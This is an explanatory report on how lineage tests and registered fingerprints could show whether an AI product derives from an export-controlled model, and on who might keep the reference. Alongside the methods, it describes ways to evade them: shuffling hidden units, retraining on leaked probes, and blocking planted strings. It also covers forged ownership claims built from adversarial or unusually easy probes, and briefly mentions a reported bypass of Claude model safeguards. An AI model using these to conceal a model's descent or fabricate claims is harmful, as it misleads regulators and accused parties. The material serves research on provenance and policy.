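# Reference fingerprints and reference copies of controlled AI models: who keeps them and who runs the tests

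## Why a lineage test needs something to compare against

An AI model is physically a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The weights and the model's architecture (the design that fixes how the numbers combine) make up the entire working model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it.

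A derivative is a model made from another model. A developer can make one by fine-tuning, which means training the original a little further on new examples to suit a particular task. Merging blends the weights of two or more models. Compression makes a model smaller, for instance by storing each number less precisely. Distillation trains a new model on the original's answers to a very large number of questions, so the developer doesn't need the original's weights.

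A model adapted from another does not have to carry its parent's name. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on China after a seven-month investigation, warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees judged such derivatives far harder to trace than a piece of equipment. One of the companies they examined, Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built a proprietary coding model on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as Uren (2026) recounts in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. Townsend (2026), in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reported research from the technology company Cisco showing that labels of national origin can obscure the models a product depends on. The committees'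 chairmen want to ban Chinese models from US federal systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, but such a ban is hard to apply to a renamed derivative unless someone can establish its descent.

A lineage test is a statistical comparison used to assess whether a suspect model derives from a given original, so it needs some record of the original. That record is easy to get for Kimi K2.5, because anyone can download its weights. When a developer keeps a model's weights secret and a government restricts the model's export, somebody has to hold the record, guard it and be believed when they report a match.

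### File hashes and fingerprints

The simplest record of a file is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Identical files give identical strings, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that gives the same one. Companies already use hashes to check model files. Uren notes that DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the congressional investigators that it does this. Hashes are a sensible way to detect a corrupted or doctored download, but they can't identify derivatives, because even a slight change to a file produces a completely different hash.

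Suppose a toy model has four weights, and one step of fine-tuning changes each weight slightly. The table shows the fine-tuned model alongside an exact copy of the original and an unrelated model. Its last column gives the cosine similarity, a standard measure of whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they have no direction in common.

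| Model | Weights | Same hash as the original? | Cosine similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.80, −0.30, 0.50, 0.10 | Yes | 1 |
| After one step of fine-tuning | 0.7998, −0.2999, 0.4996, 0.0997 | No | 0.99999994 |
| Unrelated model | −0.40, 0.70, 0.20, 0.60 | No | −0.36 |

A tester who has only the hashes cannot tell the fine-tuned copy from the unrelated model, because both hashes differ from the original's in about half their bits. If the tester also has the original's weights, they can see at once that the fine-tuned copy's weights are almost the same.

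Similarity is a matter of degree, and a similarity score means little until the tester knows what scores unrelated models get. Models share training data and design choices, so testers cannot assume that unrelated models will score zero. They therefore need comparison models that they know are independent of the original. If independent models usually score around 0.2 and the suspect scores 0.9, descent is a good explanation, but if independent models often reach 0.85, the same 0.9 is weak evidence of descent.

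The tester can sometimes use a fingerprint instead of the full weights. A fingerprint is a set of measurements of a model, much smaller than the weights, that the model's derivatives tend to share. It may summarise the weights or record how the model answers chosen inputs. Unlike a hash, which identifies one exact file, a good fingerprint still matches after someone has altered the file.

The measurements a tester can make depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the tester can read the weights and run the toy calculation above, or a more sophisticated one, on the real model. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read the answers. Ordinary customers of a commercial model have black-box access. According to Harvard Law Review, they send a prompt over the internet and receive a reply, but never see the weights, architecture or source code.

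An investigator might have the original model's weights on a secure machine but only be able to query the suspect model, for example because it runs on a server abroad. The investigator then has to compare the two models' answers, although having the original's weights may help in choosing what to ask. Testers also have reason to compare answers when they suspect distillation, since a distilled model takes its behaviour from the original but none of its weights. Distillation is a current concern because, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from leading American models.

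### What "controlled" has meant in law

A model is controlled if a law or an agreement forbids anyone to pass on its weights, or access to them, without permission. The US government has tried one measure to control weights and another to control access, but neither is in force as of early December 2026.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export licensing for the Commerce Department, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule restricted chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, including any later fine-tuning, and an exporter would have needed a licence for every destination in the world. The Bureau did not believe that any existing model met the criteria yet, but it expected the most advanced ones to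 do so soon.

Published weights were exempt, which makes sense because a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The exemption also covered a closed model built on published weights if the additional training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. To check a claim to that exemption, an official applying the rule would have had to establish the closed model's lineage, meaning which model it was built from.

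In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Some later accounts, including Harvard Law Review's, treat that announcement as the repeal, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the formal repeal to 19 November 2026.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed the control on access in a letter to one company, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement covered every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The reported concern was a method of bypassing the models' safeguards to use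 their ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models. According to the withdrawal letter, as reported in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own statement, summarised by MLex (2026) the next day, added that Mythos 5 was cleared for US organisations and that the company would coordinate with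 the government on widening access to other partners. Some restriction on Mythos 5 therefore seems to have continued by agreement, at least for a while, after the legal requirement ended.

The June letter went further than the 2025 rule. Mayer Brown regards it as potentially the first time that Commerce has treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also treated remote use of the model as an export, although the Bureau had taken the opposite view for years. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, under the older view, a company exported nothing by letting foreigners use software on an American server, so long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Anthropic's weights had stayed in the United States throughout. Reddie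 (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crossed the border as access to a capability. One customer sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority, and the legal point was still unsettled when the requirement lapsed.

The purpose of a lineage test depends on whether a government controls weights or access. If it controls weights, the breach to look for is a copied file, or a fine-tuned or compressed descendant of one. If it controls access, the breach could also be distillation. Harvard Law Review expected Commerce to argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer. In both cases, a match would show only that one model descends from another. An investigator would still have to find out who moved the file or collected the answers, when they did it, and whether they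 had a licence.

As of early December 2026, no published US rule requires a licence for exporting AI model weights as such. The November rule deleted the export classification for weights, 4E091. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also deleted a companion provision that had extended US jurisdiction to some weights trained or modified abroad. The rule's new controls apply to advanced chips and to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says these controls are meant to close a route around existing hardware restrictions. The export proposals that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* as candidates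 for the annual defence bill also concern chips.

This could change quickly. Letters like the one of 12 June are confidential, so another developer could be subject to one now without the public knowing. The law firms' accounts of the November rule mention no change to the powers that Commerce invoked in June, so it could presumably use them again. China may also move first. In October its Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and the draft could restrict the overseas deployment of models deemed "world-leading", as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The proposal was still a draft in mid-November.

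Who keeps the reference for a controlled model therefore depends mostly on rules that governments have not yet written. No public registry of fingerprints for such models is known to exist, and any comparison of possible custodians must rely on inference from how the tests work and from arrangements in other fields.

### Keeping, testing and acting

Suppose a government controls a model and suspects that a product sold abroad derives from it. A custodian has to keep a reference, either a full copy of the weights (a reference copy) or a fingerprint, and be able to show that nobody has altered it since it was deposited. A tester has to get access to the suspect product, choose the comparison models, decide what score counts as a match, and report the result. Somebody then has to act on that result. A licensing authority may refuse a licence, a prosecutor may bring a case, or the developer may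 close accounts or sue.

Each of these jobs offers a chance to bias the result, so an organisation that did them all would work quickly but have every one of those chances. A custodian who also tests could choose the threshold or the comparison models after seeing the suspect's score, or could replace the reference with one built to match. Honest error is probably a more common danger. If nobody else has the reference, nobody else can repeat the test, and a badly chosen set of comparison models goes unnoticed. The accused party has to trust an organisation that may gain from the result. That organisation might also prefer not to find a match, if it let the weights leak through its own carelessness.

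These are inferences from the design of the tests, not lessons from a known dispute over a controlled model's lineage. The closest precedent is the June episode, which concerned safeguards rather than lineage. The government assessed the evidence and acted on it, and Anthropic could not examine the full case. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own product, but outsiders had little evidence for deciding who was right, and the general public lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

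Private companies can face a similar conflict. Reddie points out that policymakers now ask AI firms to innovate, compete globally, protect national security and enforce ambiguous policy goals all at once, while the firms' commercial incentives may not match the public's. He was writing about who gets access to models, but the same conflict would presumably arise if a firm had to rule on whether a competitor's model descends from its own.

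There are three main candidates for custodian. The developer already has the weights. A national testing institute may have worked with the model before its release, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it helped test Fable 5's safeguards. An international body could hold references for several states. Any of the three might also run the tests, or might leave them to someone else.

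## What each kind of test needs from the original model

What a custodian has to keep depends on the test. Some lineage tests need the original's weights, which fill many gigabytes for a large model. Others need only a few dozen questions and a record of the original's answers. Researchers have tried these tests almost entirely on models that anyone can download, most of them far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so any estimate of the tests' accuracy on a controlled model is an extrapolation.

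### Comparing two sets of weights

A tester who can get the weights of both the original and the suspect model can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started from separate random weights. Training normally begins with random weights, but a developer who fine-tunes an existing model starts from that model's weights, and traces of them survive a great deal of further training.

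The test relies on the order of the hidden units in a neural network. Each layer contains thousands of these small calculating elements, whose results feed the next layer. Their order is arbitrary, so anyone can shuffle them and, by rearranging the connections to match, keep the model's answers exactly the same. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the order, so the 17th unit in a derivative still resembles the 17th unit in the original. In an independent model, the 17th unit is no more likely to resemble the original's 17th unit than any other.

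The tester first scores how similar the two models' weights are, position by position. They then shuffle the original's hidden units at random, score the shuffled copy against the suspect, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

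If the models are independent, the real order's score is equally likely to have any rank among the scores of the shuffled copies. With 99 shuffles, it has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first, so a real score higher than all 99 gives p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four shuffled copies equal or exceed the real score, p = 5/100 = 0.05.

The shuffled copies serve as comparison models, so the tester doesn't have to find any. The guarantee against false matches holds whatever the suspect model's developer did, as long as the original model's developer used a training method that treats all hidden units alike, which the standard methods do.

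With 99 shuffles, p can never fall below 0.01, and more shuffles take more computing. Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster version, in which the tester pairs the units one-to-one so that the pairs are as alike as possible overall, then measures how closely that pairing follows the original order. Statisticians already know how this measure behaves for independent models, so the tester needs no shuffling and can combine the results from every layer.

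Among 21 models that share the design of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, the tests identified all 69 related pairs out of 210 pairs in total. For the related pairs whose figures are published in full, the faster version gave p-values too small for a computer's standard arithmetic to represent. One of the derivatives, a mathematics model called Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B.

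Someone can defeat this version by shuffling a derivative's hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer a more robust test. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", which must be moved together or the model stops working properly. The tester pairs the two models' units once by their gate responses and again by their up responses, then checks whether the two pairings agree. The more robust test has no exact guarantee, but its output on 141 unrelated pairs behaved much as a true p-value would. It still recognised a derivative after the researchers retrained one of the derivative's layers from scratch. It could also compare models of different sizes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta probably reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

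Neither version detects distillation. A distilled model is trained from its own random starting weights, so it counts as independent by definition. The tests also can't distinguish a model derived from the controlled model from one that only shares an ancestor with it. Suppose a developer builds a closed model on published weights and a government then controls that model. Every other model built on the same weights would match it, although none of them came from it.

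A custodian might need to keep only part of the model's weights. Each layer yields its own valid p-value, and in one experiment the first layer alone linked the older model GPT-2 to a fine-tuned version, with a p-value around 10^-61. In Llama 2 7B, the up weights of one layer are about 45 million numbers, less than 1% of the model, and nobody could run the model from them. Keeping one layer is an inference from the test's design, and no custodian is known to have tried it. The test could also miss a derivative that left out that layer.

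The suspect's weights are usually harder to get. Without them, the tester has to compare answers.

### Comparing answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need only to send text to the original, the suspect and a set of comparison models. The tester draws a large number of short random prompts, avoiding those with an obvious continuation, and records the next token that each model produces. The matching rate between two models is

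μ = number of prompts on which both give the same next token / number of prompts

The tester calculates how often the suspect matches the original and how often it matches each comparison model. They report that the suspect descends from the original only if it matches the original significantly more often than it matches each of the others.

Suppose the tester uses 1,000 prompts, and the suspect agrees with the original on 500 and with the closest comparison model on 400. According to a z-test, a standard way to compare two proportions, a gap this large would arise by luck less than once in 100,000 times. If the suspect instead agreed with the original on only 420, luck would produce such a gap almost one time in five, and the tester could not report a match.

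Each extra comparison increases the risk of a misleading result by chance, so Nikolić and colleagues tighten the threshold with the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With three comparison models, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/3, the next no more than 0.05/2, and the largest no more than 0.05. If any p-value exceeds its limit, the tester reports no match.

The method was tested on two collections totalling over 600 models. With 3,000 prompts per model, at least nine in ten reported matches were right (precision of 90–95%), and the test found at least eight in ten of the real derivatives (recall of 80–90%). In these trials, the tester had to pick the parent from a list. When the tester had one suspected parent in mind, as the custodian of a controlled model would, precision was close to 100% and recall was similar.

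More prompts made precision worse. In the example above, a gap of 42% against 40% is unremarkable with 1,000 prompts, but with 10,000 prompts chance would produce it only about once in 500 times. The difference is then almost certainly real, but the cause may be similar training data instead of descent. A tester who keeps adding prompts until the result is significant will eventually report many relationships that don't exist.

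The choice of comparison models matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four, picked at random, precision fell to 55% on a collection of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied collection. Coding models resemble one another, so if the comparison set has none, that ordinary similarity looks like evidence of derivation. Including a comparison model that itself derives from the original causes the opposite error, because it raises the similarity threshold and the test then misses real derivatives.

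Both mistakes would be easy to make with a leading closed model. The natural models to compare it with are its competitors' closed models, which the tester would need permission to query at length. Some competitors may also have trained on the original's answers, given the large-scale harvesting that federal investigators reported, so the tester couldn't be sure that their models were independent of the original.

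Similar answers may also not be good evidence of descent at all. Zhu and colleagues measured how much various models' next-token predictions differed from Llama 2's. CodeLlama's differed more than Amber's, even though CodeLlama derives from Llama 2 and Amber doesn't. Well-chosen comparison models reduce this problem, but a tester would do better to ask questions on which unrelated models rarely agree.

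In *Stemma* (July 2026), Zhang, Safronov and Martin set out to find such questions. They named the method after the family trees that scholars draw for old manuscripts by tracing variants inherited from copy to copy. Their probes are multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong in an unusual way.

To build a fingerprint, the tester starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. They put each question to the original four times, rotating the options so that each one appears once under every letter. They record the original's next-token scores, which show how strongly it favours A, B, C or D. A question is useful if the original meets four conditions:

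- it chooses the same option wherever that option appears;
- it prefers that option to the runner-up by a wide margin, so that a little fine-tuning is unlikely to change the choice;
- its choice is wrong, because related and unrelated models alike tend to share right answers;
- an unrelated model seldom makes the same choice.

The fingerprint consists of the best 40 questions and the original's choices. The tester then asks the suspect model these questions, again with four rotations each, and needs only its written replies. The score is the share of those 160 replies that match the original's choice.

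Selecting the questions makes a large difference. The researchers used Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the original. On 40 random questions, its fine-tuned version matched the original's choice 32 times and an independently trained Qwen model matched it 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the fine-tuned version matched it 39 times and the independently trained model 10 times.

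Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 models. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs passed, Stemma found 87.8% of the related ones. A related pair scored higher than an unrelated pair 96.7% of the time. In another trial, the researchers changed how the suspect models were running, for example by adding role-play instructions or letting them look up documents, and Stemma found 93.5% of related pairs at the same threshold.

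On the main benchmark, the method of Nikolić and colleagues found only 19.4% of related pairs at that threshold. Much of the trouble came from formatting. The testers sent plain text to many of the originals but wrapped the same text in chat-service markers for the suspects, which was enough to change the next token. When everything used plain text, the older method ranked pairs slightly better than Stemma overall, although Stemma still did best at the strict threshold. Stemma's developers ran this comparison themselves, but it is still convincing evidence that a tester who can't put the original and the suspect in the same format may miss most derivatives.

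When derivatives are rare, a test with a 1% false-positive rate can produce more false matches than true ones. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 products, of which 10 derive from a controlled model. At Stemma's strict threshold, it should expect about nine true matches and ten false ones. A match is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it is not enough on its own to justify punishing anyone, and Zhang and colleagues advise against relying on the score alone. They also counted any two members of the same family as related, so a high score may mean that a product is a sibling of the controlled model rather than a derivative of it.

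### Looking a suspect up in a gallery

Stemma's probes are specific to one original model. A custodian of many models might prefer to put the same questions to all of them and store the answers. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a gallery of such answers.

Each model answers 20 everyday instructions four times each. A separate program converts every answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. The custodian stores eight such profiles for each model, gathered at different randomness settings. To identify a suspect model, the tester collects 80 answers from it, measures its distance from every stored profile instruction by instruction, and picks the nearest.

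The repetition is necessary because a commercial model rarely answers the same way twice. For each instruction, the squared distance that the tester measures will on average be

true squared distance + (variation in the suspect's answers / number of its answers) + (variation in the reference's answers / number of its answers)

Collecting four answers per instruction instead of one cuts the two error terms to a quarter. The tester doesn't know the suspect model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's profile by slightly more than the typical difference between two models of the same family. In a smaller trial with 30 models and a trained classifier, storing eight profiles per model instead of one raised accuracy from 82% to 99%.

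With 115 models in the gallery, the nearest profile was the right one 81.29% of the time, compared with less than 1% for random guessing. Hu and colleagues also compressed the profiles to four kilobytes each with little or no loss of accuracy, whereas the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model typically take up about 14 gigabytes.

These figures come from a trial in which every suspect was already in the gallery. A real suspect may be a model that the custodian has never seen, and the nearest profile will then belong to the wrong model. Hu and colleagues added a filter to reject such suspects. When they set it to accept about 95% of the models in the gallery, it also accepted 52.17% of those outside it, which would then be misidentified.

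The gallery also identifies exact versions of a model, not descendants. It would help an investigator who suspects someone is running an unchanged stolen copy under another name. For claims about ancestry, Hu and colleagues call for supporting evidence and an appeal process.

### Using evidence from training

A developer also has a record of the order in which it fed the training data to the model, which outsiders can't reconstruct. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this order as a fingerprint. A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which older writing still shows faintly. Language models similarly retain traces of earlier training examples, though they memorise recent ones slightly better.

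The tester picks random excerpts from the training data and notes when each appeared in training. They then get the suspect's probability for each excerpt and calculate the rank correlation between these probabilities and the training order. A positive correlation means the suspect tends to assign higher probabilities to later excerpts. If the developer shuffled the data at random, as is normal practice, an independent model can show this pattern only by chance, so the p-value is exact. This holds even if the independent model was trained on the same data in a different order.

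Some text is easier to predict than other text, which adds a lot of noise. The tester can remove much of this noise by comparing the suspect's probabilities with those of an unrelated model, which reduced the number of queries needed about tenfold. The comparison model makes this test more sensitive, but in the matching-rate test a poor one can create a false match.

The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the tester needs many excerpts to detect them. With 100,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 fine-tuned versions of Pythia, an open family of models, and got p-values of 10^-8 or less for all but four, which were all of the smallest size tested. The three weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. For 12 derivatives of OLMo, another open family, the tests used at least a million excerpts each.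 Every p-value was below 10^-4, and all but three were below 10^-13.

The method also revealed what is almost certainly a mistake in the documentation of a widely used Pythia model. The model is labeled as trained on data with duplicates removed, but its answers showed no correlation with the order of that data. They did correlate with the order of the unfiltered data, at a p-value of about 10^-60. A custodian who relied on the developer's paperwork could easily have stored the wrong record.

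The test works best when the suspect model's operator reveals token probabilities, which many commercial services don't. Kuditipudi and colleagues also estimated them from written replies, and obtained low p-values with one reply per excerpt. Sending hundreds of thousands of excerpts would still be expensive, and the operator might notice and block them.

Sometimes the tester can't query the suspect model and has only its published text. One version of the test looks for overlaps between that text and the training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens of text. In another version, the developer repeats the last part of training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than it fits the retrained copies. In experiments with very small models, 320 tokens were enough, but the developer has to keep an intermediate copy of the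 weights and pay for the retraining.

Developers may be reluctant to give anyone the full record, because they could reveal trade secrets or face copyright claims. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that a third party can check the result.

A developer can instead plant a secret in the model before release. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2024 method in which the developer fine-tunes the model on a secret random string. The tester later gives the suspect model the beginning of the string and checks whether it produces the rest. An independent model would have almost no chance of doing so. The custodian needs to keep only the string.

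The developer has to plant the secret prompt before a copy leaves its control. If the prompt leaks, the operator of a derivative can block it, and the developer can't add a new one to copies that have already left. Kuditipudi and colleagues object that planting, unlike the training-order test, alters the model. Nikolić and colleagues warn that such alterations may reduce the model's quality, and that marks of this general kind often survive ordinary customisation poorly.

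### The material each test requires

The table lists what each method would require from a custodian. The entries on storage and new probes are partly inferences from how the tests work, because the researchers weren't designing a registry.

| Test | Material held | Can the custodian compute it once and store it? | New probes without the model? | Access to the suspect | Catches distilled models? |
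|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of weights | The original's weights, or perhaps one layer | Yes, but it is all or part of the model itself | Not applicable, as the test compares weights | Weights | No, it counts them as independent |
| Matching rate | Ability to query the original, or its stored answers | Yes, for a fixed set of prompts | No | Written replies | No separate result |
| Selected exam questions | 40 questions and the original's choices; its next-token scores to select them | Yes | No | Written replies | Some in the trial, but no separate result |
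| Gallery of response profiles | Answers to shared instructions at several settings | Yes | No | Written replies | Not designed to detect descent |
| Training order | Ordered record of the training data, or part of it | Yes | Yes, by drawing fresh excerpts | Token probabilities, or many written replies | Not tested |
| Planted secret | The secret string | Yes, if planted before release | No | Written replies | Not tested |

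As the last column shows, none of these tests has a separate success rate for distillation, which is a serious gap because distillation is a main concern under controls on access. Zhang and colleagues did include distilled models, but reported them together with the other derivatives. Even a separate rate would need careful interpretation, because developers often distil by fine-tuning an existing open model on another model's answers. A match may then identify only the source of the student's weights, not its teacher. For now, lineage tests suit controls on weights much better than controls on access.

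### When a fingerprint is enough and when it isn't

A stored fingerprint is enough for routine screening. Once the tester has Stemma's 40 questions and the original model's choices, checking a suspect takes about 38 seconds on the researchers' hardware and doesn't require contact with the original. Nikolić and colleagues also note that a tester can reuse one set of the original's answers against many suspects, as long as nobody is trying to evade the test.

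A fingerprint can even settle some disputes, such as a complaint by the accused company that the tester chose unsuitable comparison models. The matching-rate test compares those models with the suspect, so the tester can add better ones at any time and give them the same prompts. The original's stored answers remain valid. With Stemma, the tester can also try the 40 questions on more unrelated models to see how often they reach the same score.

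But if the probes leak, the custodian needs a live reference copy, one that can still be run. An operator who knows the 40 questions could train the suspect model to answer them differently, and neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their methods against an opponent who adapts in this way. Building a new set takes about four and a half minutes, but the custodian has to run the original to find other questions that it gets wrong in its own distinctive way.

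The custodian could prepare for this by making several sets at the start and keeping most of them sealed. That would help if one set leaked, but not if the operator changed how the suspect handles exam questions in general. Zhang and colleagues recommend drawing probes from a mixture of sources or from private questions, and a custodian could do both before giving up access to the model. Of these fingerprints, only the training-order record offers a large supply of new probes after the model has gone, but it is the one developers would least like to hand over.

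A stronger reason to keep a copy is that new methods may need different data from the original. A custodian who stored next-token answers in 2025 for the matching-rate test could not have turned them into a Stemma fingerprint in 2026, because those answers don't show how the original ranks the options in an exam question. The custodian would still have had only a test that, on the newer benchmark, missed four-fifths of derivatives at the strict threshold. Anyone who still had the model could have made the new fingerprint within minutes. A fingerprint made today will probably become outdated while the model is still sensitive, since controlled models may remain sensitive for years and two of the methods above appeared in the second half of 2026.

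The tester may also need the original model if the accused contests the result. The accused might say that the stored answers never came from the controlled model, or that a difference in formatting distorted the score. The simplest reply is to run the original again in front of an observer both sides accept. If a court orders the accused to produce its weights, the tester can compare the two models' weights, which is a much stronger test, but only if somebody has kept the original's.

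Access to the developer's public service is a poor substitute for a copy of the model. These services usually don't return the full scores that Stemma needs, and developers update and retire models. Controls can also cut off access without warning, as happened with Fable 5 in June 2026.

The tester doesn't have to hold the live copy, however, because whoever has it can run the tester's questions and return the scores. For most purposes the tester could work from a fingerprint, with a right to have the original run again if the probes leak, a better method appears or the accused disputes the result.

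## How a fingerprint is registered and how a false entry is caught

A fingerprint cannot settle a dispute if the accused company can reasonably suspect that someone chose or altered it to produce a match. To guard against this, the developer registers the fingerprint with a registrar before any dispute begins, and the tester must later use the registered version. The registrar may also be the custodian, but it does not need to hold the model to record and date an entry.

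### Making a dated entry

Registration relies on a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes a file's content without revealing it. The process has four steps:

1. The developer finishes training the model and generates its fingerprint, for example a set of probes and the model's answers to them.
2. The developer computes a commitment from the model and the fingerprint together.
3. The developer publishes the commitment somewhere that gives it a reliable date, such as a public noticeboard or the registrar's log.
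4. If a dispute arises, the developer opens the commitment by giving the tester the files behind it. The tester recomputes the value, checks that it agrees with the published one, and runs the lineage test.

A simple commitment is a hash of all the material joined end to end:

commitment = SHA-256(random number, developer's name, model, probes, expected answers)

The result is 32 bytes long, however large the model. The developer can't swap in more convenient probes later without changing this value. The random number stays secret until the developer opens the commitment. If the commitment didn't include it, anyone with a copy of the files could confirm that they were the registered ones.

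Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, reviewed 16 schemes for proving that one model was stolen or derived from another, and set out the general form of a claim. It consists of a set of samples (the probes), their labels (the expected answers), any auxiliary data the method needs, and a dated commitment that covers all of these along with the model and the accuser's identity. A judge accepts the claim only if four things are true:

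- the accuser's model gives the expected answers;
- the suspect model gives them too;
- the commitment agrees with the material that the accuser has opened;
- the commitment is older than any that the suspect's developer has made for its own model.

Neither model has to give every expected answer. The judge calculates a score for each,

score = number of probes that get the expected answer / number of probes

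and requires both scores to exceed a threshold. The judge can question the suspect through its public service, without its operator's knowledge, but has to run the accuser's actual model. A developer who wants to bring a claim years later must therefore still have the exact file it committed to.

If commitments aren't dated, an accuser can easily make a false claim by querying the suspect model first, looking for its peculiarities, and assembling probes that fit that model alone. If the commitment must predate the suspect model, the accuser has to choose the probes before that model exists. Most of the schemes under review didn't explicitly require dating, and in 2023 Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a dated commitment.

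Honest developers also have reasons to register early. A company that hasn't registered its model has no registration date to compare with an accuser's. If a thief registers a stolen model before its real developer does, the thief has the earlier date. The safest time to register a controlled model is therefore before anyone outside the company can use it.

### Probes built to match everyone's models

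A date shows when the accuser chose the probes, but not how. Suppose a teacher accuses one pupil of copying from another because both gave the same ten wrong answers. The match is strong evidence if the rest of the class got those questions right, but worthless if the teacher picked trick questions that nearly everyone gets wrong, even if the teacher wrote them down months before the exam.

Liu and colleagues showed that an accuser can find such trick questions for image classifiers, which are models that label pictures. They used adversarial examples, pictures with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. An adversarial example made for one classifier often fools others too, so the accuser can register a set of them and wait for somebody else to train a model that makes the same mistakes.

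One of the attacked fingerprinting methods already used adversarial examples, and a dishonest accuser hardly has to change the procedure. An honest developer trains some derivatives and some independent models, then adjusts each picture until the derivatives mislabel it as intended and the independent models don't. The dishonest accuser drops the condition about independent models, or reverses it so that they have to make the mistake too, and the resulting file looks like any other entry.

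In a trial on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, an independent model with a different design and different training data gave the expected wrong label for 94.3% of the probes, above the strictest threshold considered, 87%. Making 100 probes took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, after the accuser had trained ten practice models at 18 minutes each. Even an accuser's model that was right only 75% of the time could support false claims against a model that was right 86% of the time, at a moderate threshold.

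The researchers also tried the attack on Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service. They knew neither its design nor its training data, so they trained their own models on a public collection of face photographs. Rekognition gave the expected wrong label for about 68% of the probes, which was enough to pass the strictest threshold for all five schemes that count matching labels. The attack also succeeded against a sixth scheme, which checks for traces of the training data. The face task had only two labels, so any mistake matched the expected wrong label, but attacks on a ten-label task also worked.

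The attack in *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does the opposite and uses unusually easy pictures, which every competent model labels correctly and with great confidence. This is possible because some fingerprints compare two models' responses without requiring the responses to be wrong. The accuser adjusts each picture once, in whatever direction makes their own model more confident.

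One of their targets was ModelDiff, which measures the distance between two models' response patterns. On SDogs120, a set of dog photographs, the attack reduced the average distance from the accuser's model to independent models from 0.131 to 0.093. The average for real derivatives was 0.108, so the independent models now looked more closely related to the accuser's model than the derivatives did. The same thing happened on a set of flower photographs, where the average distance to independent models fell from 0.114 to 0.083, while the average for derivatives was 0.092.

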